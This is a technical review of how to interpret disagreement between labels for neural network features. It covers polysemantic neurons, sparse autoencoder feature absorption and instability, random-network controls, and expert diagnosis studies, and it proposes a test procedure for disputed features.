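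In user studies with more than 200 participants, the SemanticLens scores correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. The participants judged the same kind of top images that the formula uses, so the studies can't show whether the participants or the formula would detect a meaning missing from those images.

Foote's method tries to ignore whatever the neuron ignores. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of numbers that a neuron receives and $\mathbf{w}$ is its list of input weights, the neuron embedding is

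$$\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{w}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Adding up the entries of $\mathbf{e}$ is the next step in computing the neuron's activation, so the embedding records which inputs contributed to it.

Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 2, 0), a contract is represented as (3, 0, 4) and a recipe as (0, 3, 4). The two representations have a cosine similarity of 0.64 because they share the third number, which has a weight of 0 and so doesn't affect the neuron. Multiplying each number by its weight gives the neuron embeddings (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0), which have a similarity of 0. Both texts activate the neuron equally, but the contract does so through the first number and the recipe through the second.

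Across GPT-2 small, multiplying by the weights reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Tighter clusters aren't necessarily more correct, and Foote had no known meanings to check them against. Still, this method seems less likely than PRISM's to split a feature by topics that don't affect it.

Any clustering algorithm can find groups in random data. Gupta and Kumar (2025) try to address this problem in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. Their index for image neurons multiplies three scores, which measure how well a neuron's top 50 image patches separate into clusters, how well the clusters match the classes in the dataset, and how much better the best name for each cluster fits than the second-best name. They compare each score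 with its values on scrambled data and convert it to a scale on which 0.5 means chance.

The index separated real neurons from scrambled data with an AUC of 0.987 in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 0.940 in an earlier one. This doesn't show that it can separate polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones, since a neuron for dogs might also have neat clusters for different breeds. The third score doesn't compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both clearly fit the name "dog" could score well on it.

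The scrambling is also a problem for the first score, because Gupta and Kumar rotate all the embeddings together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The clusters should be equally good before and after the rotation, so it is unclear why this score separated real from scrambled data perfectly in the late layer. The third score depends heavily on the model that matches names to images. With a different text encoder, the rank correlation was only about 0.21.

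### Related facets and shared words

Even perfect clusters don't determine how many meanings a feature has. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues distinguish a "faceted" neuron, which activates on knives, forks and spoons, from a polysemantic one, which activates on dice and poetry. Each neuron's examples would form separate clusters, but the faceted neuron's clusters share a meaning. They admit that what counts as a shared meaning is subjective.

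*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) has the same difficulty. It allows that "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or one, "aviation", but it calls a neuron active on donuts and carrots polysemantic. A reader could reasonably object that donuts and carrots are both food. The clearest cases of polysemanticity are neurons that respond to things with no obvious common category, such as the neuron in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) that is active on apples and on pictures of sport.

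We can make the choice less subjective by testing whether the broader label predicts new cases. If "cutlery" is right, the neuron should also be active on ladles or chopsticks. If "food" is right, the other neuron should also be active on bread. When such predictions hold, the clusters are facets of one meaning. If the food neuron is active on donuts and carrots but no other food, it has two meanings, and "food" is a convenient summary of them.

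Clusters can also share a word instead of a category. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron active on both "river bank" and "savings bank" may look polysemantic when it is only responding to the word "bank". One labeler might call the neuron "rivers" and another "finance".

They tested how common this is with 407 words that have at least two senses. They compared a model's neuron activations on target words in pairs of sentences, varying whether the words matched and whether their meanings matched. On average, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. This was true in all nine models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

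Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for neurons in GPT-2 that are reliably more active on one word than on others, without using information about the word's senses. Of these neurons, 67.3% were "sense-blind", meaning that their average activations for the word's two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation, and only 0.1% clearly preferred one sense. Most of them therefore seem to track the word itself.

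When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score to account for word detectors, the correction reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that the score had flagged. They describe the correction as conservative, but it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained, so we can't conclude that most polysemantic neurons are word detectors.

They also found that 18% to 36% of the SAE features active on a word with several senses were sense-blind. A sense-blind feature isn't necessarily a word detector, since a feature for plural nouns would also treat both senses of "banks" alike. Their main example was active on 47.5% of all inputs and was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", so it is too broad to be detecting one word. Its Neuronpedia label, about adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale, is wrong or badly incomplete, but the example is weak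 evidence for the authors' explanation.

### Testing each label on the other label's examples

If a feature really has two meanings and each labeler found one, each label should predict its own cluster of activating examples and fail on the other cluster. For the feature with the 70/30 split, a scorer that receives the label "contracts" should accept the contracts and reject the recipes, and the label "recipes" should do the reverse. The test needs examples that neither labeler saw. With two labels, A and B, and the cluster that each was based on, the main outcomes are:

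| A on cluster A | A on cluster B | B on cluster A | B on cluster B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | High | Two meanings |
| High | High | Low | High | A covers both clusters and B is too narrow |
| High | Low | Low | Low | B is wrong and cluster B still needs a label |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Both labels are wrong, or there is no pattern to name |

The first row isn't conclusive by itself. If a feature responds to the word "party" and its examples split into contracts and invitations, the labels "legal documents" and "celebrations" would produce the same pattern, even though the feature has one meaning. The second row is also inconclusive, because a label as vague as "text" would cover both clusters.

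Testing labels on near misses, which are texts that fit a label but may not activate the feature, shows whether the labels are too broad. If a feature responds to the word "party", the label "legal documents" would fail on contracts that never use that word. For the feature active on contracts and recipes, someone might propose the single label "written instructions", but the feature is inactive on assembly manuals, which also fit that label. Two meanings are the best explanation only if both labels correctly predict the feature's activity on their near misses and no single broader label predicts activity as well on both clusters.

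The feature with the 70/30 split also shows why ordinary scores can't replace this test. Both labels have a precision of 1, but "contracts" has a recall of 0.7 and "recipes" has a recall of 0.3. A researcher who kept only the label with the higher IoU would keep "contracts", by 0.7 to 0.3, and discard a correct description of the feature's other meaning. When a feature has two meanings, a label for either one should have high precision but incomplete recall, and the two labels should cover different examples.

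PRISM tests each label against control texts but not against the feature's other clusters. Gupta and Kumar come closer to testing between clusters with an experiment on ten neurons that scored high on their index. They took an image that strongly activated a neuron and replaced its most activating patch with another. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it.

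This suggests that the clusters differ in a way that affects the neuron's response, but the drop is puzzling because both patches came from the neuron's top 50. A neuron with two independent meanings should have responded strongly to either. Perhaps the neuron also depends on a patch's surroundings, and the second patch didn't fit its new ones. Putting patches from both clusters into the same neutral backgrounds would help show whether each can activate the neuron without the rest of its original image.

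## When does disagreement mean that the feature is poorly defined?

A poorly defined feature has no good label, unlike a feature with two meanings, which needs two labels that can each be accurate. Labelers tend to disagree about a poorly defined feature when its activating texts share no pattern. They may agree completely when the texts do share a pattern but the feature stops activating at an arbitrary boundary within it.

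### Three defects and their labels

| Defect | Labels to expect | Detection score against random texts |
|---|---|---|
| The activating texts share no pattern | A new label for each sample of texts | Near chance |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | One confident label, often for both features | High |
| Absorption: a more specific feature takes over some cases | One confident label that omits the exceptions | High |

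A labeler can nearly always find something that a few unrelated texts have in common. Suppose it considers 1,000 independent traits, such as a formal tone or a mention of money, and each is present in 30% of texts. In five random texts, about 31 of these traits will appear at least four times. Two labelers given different texts will probably pick different traits, and so will one labeler run twice. Using more texts helps because the chance that any of the 1,000 traits appears in at least 16 of 20 random texts is below 1%.

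Running a labeler repeatedly on fresh samples can help distinguish a feature with no pattern from one with several meanings. For the feature active on contracts and recipes, ten runs would keep returning the same two labels, while a feature with no pattern would keep producing new ones. Fresh samples matter because two labelers that receive the same five texts may base their labels on the same coincidence and agree.

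An arbitrary split is harder to notice. In the example from Kim and colleagues' DECODE study, one feature is active on words beginning with "sta", except for "state", which has a separate feature. Labelers usually see only texts that activate the feature, so they don't see the exception, and all of them can confidently label the first feature "words beginning with 'sta'".

When a pattern is split evenly between two rare features, a label for the whole pattern covers twice as many texts as either feature does. A detection score against random texts is unlikely to expose this, since the extra coverage barely lowers the score. If the non-activating texts all came from the other feature's half of the pattern, the label would score 0.5.

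Some splits follow a boundary that a labeler can describe in a few words, rather than an arbitrary one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in Gemma-2-2B for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

They also identified absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for words starting with S should be active on it, along with any feature for "short" itself. But SAE training penalises the use of many features at once. If the two concepts have directions $\mathbf{d}_S$ and $\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}$, at right angles and of length 1, the SAE can represent the word in two ways:

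$$1\cdot\mathbf{d}_S+1\cdot\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{\mathbf{d}_S+\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt2}$$

The left side uses two features with a total activation of 2, while the right side uses one feature that combines both directions and has an activation of 1.41. Both reconstruct the word perfectly, so the penalty favours the single feature.

Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered them all. When one occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the SAE's version of the general feature stopped activating when both were present.

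The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", which activates its own feature. The "short" feature points only slightly in the direction for S, but it is about five times as active as the S feature normally is, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

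Labelers would probably agree on the labels "words starting with S" and "the word 'short'", but neither label would show the gap. The "sta" feature may have a similar explanation, if the "state" feature carries part of the "sta" direction. The experiment on "short" could test that.

### Do features depend on the training run?

If an SAE draws some boundaries arbitrarily, a second SAE might draw them elsewhere. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then matched the features of one SAE to those of the other to maximize total similarity, once by the features' directions and once by the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same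 partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but some that appeared in only one also had good labels. One of these labels, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. Paulo and Belrose selected this example for its high score, but it shows that a feature can be missing from another SAE and still have a clear pattern.

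In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a similar direction. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The proportions depend heavily on the type of SAE. An older type had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the model's activations less accurately.

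The labels for stable and unstable features use different words. This table covers only labels with detection scores above 0.7:

| Word in the label | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

GPT-5 could predict stability from labels alone. After seeing 100 labels sorted into two unnamed groups, it sorted another 100 with 88% accuracy. Half of those labels came from unstable features, which are much rarer in a whole SAE. If GPT-5 were equally accurate on both groups, only about 58% of the features it called unstable in a whole SAE would be unstable, even leaving out features of intermediate stability.

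Unstable features tend to respond to spelling, but they can still follow a pattern. One is labeled "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", which is clear. Another responds to words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of", which looks more like a list of coincidences.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features come from different ways of dividing up the same information. This is roughly like giving a position on a map as distances north and east or as distances north-east and south-east, where neither pair of axes is more correct. In the SAEs, the individual directions of unstable features differed from run to run, but they tended to lie in a smaller space that stayed similar.

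They also built artificial data in which 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the directions they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model. If it is right for a given feature, labelers could agree on the feature's name even though another equally good SAE didn't contain it.

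Measuring stability this way requires training many SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of it within a single SAE. The best was neighbor crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and its ten nearest neighbors:

$$c_i=\frac1{10}\sum_{j\in N_{10}(i)}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

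On the small model Pythia-70M, crowding separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature is active. Combining six such measures raised the AUC to 0.869.

Lim and colleagues had expected every SAE to find isolated directions and to divide crowded regions differently, but the crowded features were the stable ones. Their evidence suggests that these features weren't matching by accident just because a crowded region contains so many directions. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches were hardly correlated with them. That check covered only stable features, so it doesn't rule out the map-like explanation for unstable ones.

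A stable feature can still lack a distinctive label. A crowded feature has close neighbors, so a label such as "plural nouns" could fit several of them.

More training data makes features more reproducible but doesn't reliably improve their labels. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Label scores showed no consistent trend, and in several settings they were higher with less data. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data will make the features match if, among other conditions, all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. The map analogy describes a case where the best solutions contain different features.

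Any measure of stability also needs a random baseline, because two large sets of random directions will contain some similar pairs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in SAEs trained with limited computing power, reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of that baseline.

### Good labels for random networks

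A stricter check on label scores is to compute them for models that should have no learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the randomized models and had a language model label the features. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the random and trained versions overlapped, while the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control where each token's representation changed at random every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

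The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\ln\pi(v)$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $v$. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one active equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Features of the random networks generally had low entropy at every layer. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract.

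Replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* offered an explanation for the high scores. A random network still represents each token consistently, so an SAE can learn single-token features, which are the easiest to label. One reply quoted a similar 2023 control by Bricken and colleagues. Their SAE on a random one-layer model found features for tokens such as "file" and "nature", along with others that they could not interpret.

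I would not call the "file" feature poorly defined, because it has a clear pattern that any competent labeler should find. The experiment shows that a high-scoring label is weak evidence that a model learned the feature, which is separate from whether the feature has a pattern. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more.

Stability is a better indicator of whether a feature is poorly defined. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although labels could still get high detection scores.

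Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The labels for these features averaged 0.88 in detection accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the labels from an ordinary SAE.

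That version is less random than it sounds. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ is any useful direction at right angles to it, the SAE can still learn

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the useful direction. The encoder could also train freely, and it controls the activity that the labels describe. When the researchers fixed the encoder weights at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The near-tie in label scores therefore shows that good labels don't require well-learned directions, but not that random patterns of activity are just as easy to label.

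Ordinary SAEs also did slightly better on other tests. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying a concept from one feature, and in 20 of 30 on changing a fact in the model's output without affecting others. SAEs could be defended on the grounds that features represent concepts in groups, but Korznikov and colleagues reply that this would undermine the practice of labeling features individually. Even when a classifier could use five features together, the ordinary SAEs led the best restricted version by only 3.0% to 7.9%. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

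Scores can also be precise without showing whether a feature is well defined. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a standard labeling test five times on one SAE and found that the average score barely changed. Chance would usually produce a difference of less than 0.016 between two runs. Because this score is an average over many features, it can be stable even if the scores for single features are unstable, as van der Ben and colleagues found. Chanin could not check the labeling test against artificial data with known features, because those features have no text for a labeler to describe.

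### Does feature quality limit the scores?

If many features are poorly defined, scores should eventually stop rising as labelers improve. In a study posted on an online forum in 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that this may already be happening. They first read the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labeling software, wrote for 50 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 inadequate: seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the model's output, three were hard to read and two were wrong.

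They then built an agent that could test its hypotheses on new texts and amplify a feature to see its effect. Human experts with similar tools also wrote labels. These are the average scores on 27 features, in percent:

| Labeler | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

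Averaged over all three tests, the experts scored 68%, the agent 82% and Delphi 84%. The study's summary gives 58% for the experts, but that is their detection score alone. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the experts' much lower average as weak evidence that the quality of the features limits the scores.

The experts' scores don't support that conclusion very well, because if poor features were holding everyone back, the experts should have scored about as well as the others, not far below them. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, so the feature itself evidently didn't prevent a high score. An expert's more detailed label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, may have struggled to apply the longer label, or the extra detail may have been wrong.

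The automatic methods had not reached their limit either. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. Some of its lead could be luck, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, but the result is hard to explain if the methods had reached a firm limit.

There is better evidence that some features are harder to label than others. The agent's and Delphi's scores correlated at 0.81 across features. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for features with at least half of their activity on a single token, and 76.7% for features with less than a tenth on any one token. But each group had only five features, and a feature whose activity is spread over many tokens could represent an abstract idea just as easily as noise.

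The study also found that over 98% of a typical feature's activity is below its strongest level, and this weaker activity looks much noisier. A feature could therefore have a clear pattern in its top examples and little or none elsewhere. Labelers given only the top examples would agree on such a feature, but those given examples from the whole range might not.

### Poorly defined or hard to put into words?

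When every label for a feature scores badly, the feature may have no pattern, or it may have one that the labelers failed to express. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, Delphi described one feature as responding to "short substrings", but it missed a simple pattern: the feature was active on tokens ending in "u". Other patterns, like a writer's style, may be easy to recognise but hard to describe.

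Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a test that starts from a label measures the quality of the label and the clarity of the feature together. One alternative is to leave out the label and show a judge five texts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't. The judge then picks the odd one out. A judge who guessed would be right a fifth of the time, and would get at least 12 out of 20 right only about once in 10,000 sets of 20.

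If the judge can pick out the odd text but every label fails, the feature probably has a pattern that the labelers couldn't put into words. The odd text should resemble the others in topic and style, or the judge might pick it out by noticing an irrelevant difference. It would also help to test strong and weak activity separately.

If the judge fails, the feature may still follow a pattern that people and language models don't notice. A researcher could then test whether separately trained SAEs contain a feature that is active on the same new texts, or whether amplifying the feature has a consistent effect. The feature that Paulo and colleagues found for words about reputation would pass the amplification test, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A feature that fails the judge's test and both of these is the best candidate for having no pattern.

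To expose an arbitrary split, the judge needs examples from both features, sorted into two groups, and then new examples to sort. Picking the odd one out wouldn't work, because "station", "static" and "Stanford" clearly belong together. A judge who can sort new words correctly has found a real boundary, even if they can't name it. If the judge recognises the shared pattern but can't tell which feature a new word will activate, the boundary is probably arbitrary. Memorising that "state" is an exception doesn't count as finding a boundary, because it wouldn't help with any other word.

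## Can disagreement be turned into a diagnosis?

Nobody can run all of these tests on every feature of a large SAE. Kim and colleagues designed DECODE to give a first diagnosis at that scale by combining labels, scores and expert judgement. They tried it on all 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma-2-9b.

### Sorting features by what went wrong

Three interpretability researchers worked through the features separately. For each feature, they could see 20 activating examples, labels from three labelers, the phrases the labelers agreed on, and nine scores (fuzzing, detection and embedding for each label). They sorted the features into five categories in three stages.

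The experts first examined pairs of features with similar directions for arbitrary boundaries, such as one separating "state" from other words beginning with "sta". DECODE calls this incoherent splitting. The experts then checked whether individual features' labels matched their activating examples, and classified the features that passed as well-explained.

In the last stage, they sorted the failures. "Missed syntax" means the labels left out a surface pattern, "missed context" means the labels left out a topic or tone, and "noisy activation" means the examples have no coherent pattern.

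Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgements in about two hours. A classifier trained on these judgements then categorised the remaining features, using numbers such as the scores, the labelers' consensus and how active each feature was. The table gives the final totals, followed in parentheses by the number of features the expert categorised by hand.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
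|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Well-explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |

All three experts put between 43% and 46% of the features in the noisy category. If that is right, better labelers would fix few of the failures. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should retrain the SAE instead of refining the labelers' prompts.

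The close match between the three totals is weaker evidence than it looks. Each total is extrapolated from 16 to 25 judgements to more than 7,000 features. In its second stage, DECODE also automatically rejects features whose average score is below a cut-off, and Kim and colleagues set the default cut-off to roughly balance accepted and rejected features. The experts could change it, but the default made a nearly even split more likely.

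The noisy category may also contain features that aren't noisy. DECODE has no category for polysemantic features, which have several meanings, so an expert who saw a mixture of contracts and recipes might reasonably have called the feature noisy. Kim and colleagues accept that polysemantic features, and features best described by their effect on the output, may need a category of their own.

### How accurate were the diagnoses?

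To check the categories, one of the paper's authors manually categorised the 233 features that at least one expert had assigned to a final category. The author consulted reasons written by the language model Claude Opus 4.8 but did not see the experts' answers. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a standard for comparison that reflects the author's reading of the categories, not as independent truth.

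They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which calculates an F1 score for each category and averages the five:

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac15\sum_{c=1}^{5}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

Here $P_c$ and $R_c$ are the method's precision and recall on category $c$. Macro-F1 gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. Only 27 of the 233 features belong to missed syntax or missed context, so a method that never used those two categories could be right on 88% of the features, but its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.60.

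Fixed rules based on the scores alone reached 0.36. The individual experts, each with a classifier, reached 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41, which looks like a poor return on two hours' work. But the errors were very different. This table gives the recall for the three larger categories:

| Category | Scores alone | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well-explained | 84% | 55–75% |
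| Noisy activation | 10% | 67–87% |

Classifying features by their scores alone missed nine out of ten noisy features and put 58% of them in the well-explained category. This may be because a vague label can score well when the non-activating texts are random. An auditor who kept every feature with good scores would keep many that a person would reject after reading the examples.

Pairs of experts reached a macro-F1 of 0.50 to 0.54, and all three together reached 0.62. Most of this gain came from replacing the classifier's answers with judgements made by hand, rather than from experts correcting one another. A single expert's judgements made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's extensions of them scored 0.23 to 0.29. With three experts, each of the 233 features had at least one judgement made by hand. Using these in place of the classifier's answers produced a net gain of 158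 correct answers across the three sessions, while majority voting produced a net gain of 9.

So an expert who reads the examples can often diagnose a feature, but the classifier does poorly at extending such diagnoses to other features, at least when they are as ambiguous as many of these 233.

### What seeing the consensus first did

Expert 2 usually read the labelers' shared phrases before the activating examples. For one feature the shared phrase was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and decided that the labels needed revision. In the last stage, the expert looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and moved the feature to well-explained. The same happened with two more features.

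Here the consensus led the expert to look for too literal a version of a good label, rather than to accept a bad label, as one might have expected. Experts 1 and 3 formed their own idea from the examples first and did not make this mistake. But there were only three experts, and they chose their own order, so the difference could come from the people rather than the order. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the examples before the consensus.

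The consensus could also be useful as a hypothesis to test. Expert 1 couldn't find a concept in one feature's examples, so they tried the phrase the labels shared, "careful examination of records". When they reread the examples, they found several that didn't fit and rejected the labels.

These are anecdotes, and the accuracy figures can't show whether consensus helps. Kim and colleagues compared scores alone with one, two and three experts, all of whom saw the consensus. The author who made the reference judgements worked from the same display, so a misleading consensus could have affected both the experts' judgements and the reference judgements. Hiding the consensus from half of a larger group of experts would test its effect directly.

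Expert 3 wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature activated, which DECODE doesn't allow. The procedure below depends on this kind of test.

### A procedure for one disputed feature

Suppose a feature is active on snippets such as "temperatures fell sharply overnight" and "shares fell sharply in early trading". One labeler calls it "weather forecasts" and another calls it "stock market reports".

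The researcher first reruns both labelers on fresh examples and on each other's examples, to see how much of the difference comes from the labeler, the examples or chance. The researcher then collects new activating texts from more than one source, across the whole range of activation, and sorts them into clusters, in this case forecasts and market reports. A scorer that receives only the label then accepts or rejects each text.

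A vague label would pass this test by accepting everything. A language model therefore writes new texts that fit each label, and the researcher runs them through the network to see how many activate the feature. The figures below are invented percentages for the four main outcomes:

| Outcome | Label | Forecasts accepted | Market reports accepted | New texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
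| Difference of wording | "quantities rising or falling" | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| | "increases and decreases" | 92 | 93 | 86 |
| One wrong label | "quantities rising or falling" | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| | "the weather" | 97 | 2 | 31 |
| Two meanings | "weather forecasts" | 95 | 2 | 90 |
| | "stock market reports" | 3 | 96 | 91 |
| | "quantities rising or falling" (added by the researcher) | 94 | 91 | 12 |
| No label that works | "official announcements" | 55 | 40 | 6 |
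| | "plans for the week" | 48 | 21 | 4 |

Each figure is based on 100 texts, so sampling error alone can move it by up to about 10 points, which makes 94 and 91 effectively equal. Each acceptance rate also needs a control that uses a label from another feature, because Chen found that a small scorer trained on Neuronpedia's stored snippets without any labels reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels.

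If two labels differ only in wording, they predict the same activity, so either will do. But their agreement has been checked only on the new texts in the test. If another feature responds to the word "plunged" in place of this one, both labels will wrongly include that word, and nobody will notice unless it appears in those texts. Both labelers may also have missed a third kind of text that appears in neither cluster.

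Sometimes the methods disagree because one label is wrong. "The weather" doesn't cover the market reports, and most new texts about weather don't activate the feature, so the researcher can discard it as a description of the input. The label might still describe the output, if the feature makes the model more likely to write about weather. The researcher should test this by amplifying the feature before discarding the label altogether.

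Good results on inputs don't reliably predict the result of that experiment. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search SAEs for features, reports that several agents found features that separate texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features could reliably steer what the model wrote.

The third label in this group matters most. It covers both clusters, but the feature stays inactive on new texts about rising birth rates or falling attendance, so the feature has two meanings rather than a single broad one.

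The researcher also needs a rule against joining labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that if labels can be any length, a label for a polysemantic feature can list several unrelated triggers and get an inflated score. For example, "weather forecasts or stock market reports" would score well in every column but should count as two labels.

Real cases can be harder to classify. *MetaSAEs* (2026), a paper on training SAEs to learn features that don't break down into simpler ones, describes a feature active on both baked cookies and browser cookies. The paper's own SAE gives each sense a separate feature. Other examples in the paper mix senses of "too", "let" and "flash". In each case, one label, such as "the word 'cookies'", might predict activity as well as two would. I would then say the feature has one meaning, although an auditor looking for text about web tracking would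 still get false alarms from recipes.

If both labels score poorly everywhere, the clusters may just be groups that the algorithm found in noise. The odd-one-out test can help show whether the feature has no pattern or has one that neither labeler could express. A scorer that misunderstood the labels would produce the same low scores, so a second scorer is worth trying before giving up on the feature.

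### Testing the procedure on planted cases

A procedure can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Shi and colleagues make this point about SAE benchmarks, where a score can be reliable and distinguish between SAEs without measuring whether they found the right features. To check whether a diagnosis is correct, researchers need features whose problems they created themselves. No published study seems to have tested a diagnosis of labeler disagreement this way, but such features would not be hard to make.

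**Two known features merged.** Take two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are never active together, and define an artificial feature whose activation on each token $x$ is

$$g(x)=\max\left(\frac{f_1(x)}{m_1},\frac{f_2(x)}{m_2}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the highest activations of the two features. Without the division, the stronger feature might supply all the top examples. The safest ingredients are features that a simple rule can check, such as the one for Arabic script. The procedure should report two meanings. Changing the mixture of examples from 50/50 to 98/2 would show how rare a second meaning can be before the procedure misses it.

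Merging features for forks and spoons would be a useful control, because "cutlery" should then win as a single label.

Labelers that read a feature's direction need a different test, because $g$ has no single direction. Meng and colleagues come close to such a test by injecting two known directions together. For "exhaustion and fatigue" and "deadlines and timeframes", their labeler wrote "deadlines and exhaustion", which keeps the two ideas separate. For river names and overflowing, it wrote "river overflow", which sounds like a single idea. These are selected examples, but counting such fusions over many pairs would measure how often its labels obscure a second meaning.

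SAEs of different sizes can supply more realistic cases than merged features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares a polysemantic feature in an SAE with about 4,000 features to more specific features in one with about 131,000. A question about Autobots activates the small SAE's feature and the large SAE's feature for the Transformers franchise, but none of the other specific features in the comparison. These cases are less certain than merged features because the large SAE's features are only stand-ins for the true meanings.

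People see patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, the two annotators disagreed about whether there was a pattern at all for 6 of 33 random directions (18%) and 2 of 25 neurons (8%). That difference could easily be chance, so such disagreement would not have been a dependable warning that a direction was random.

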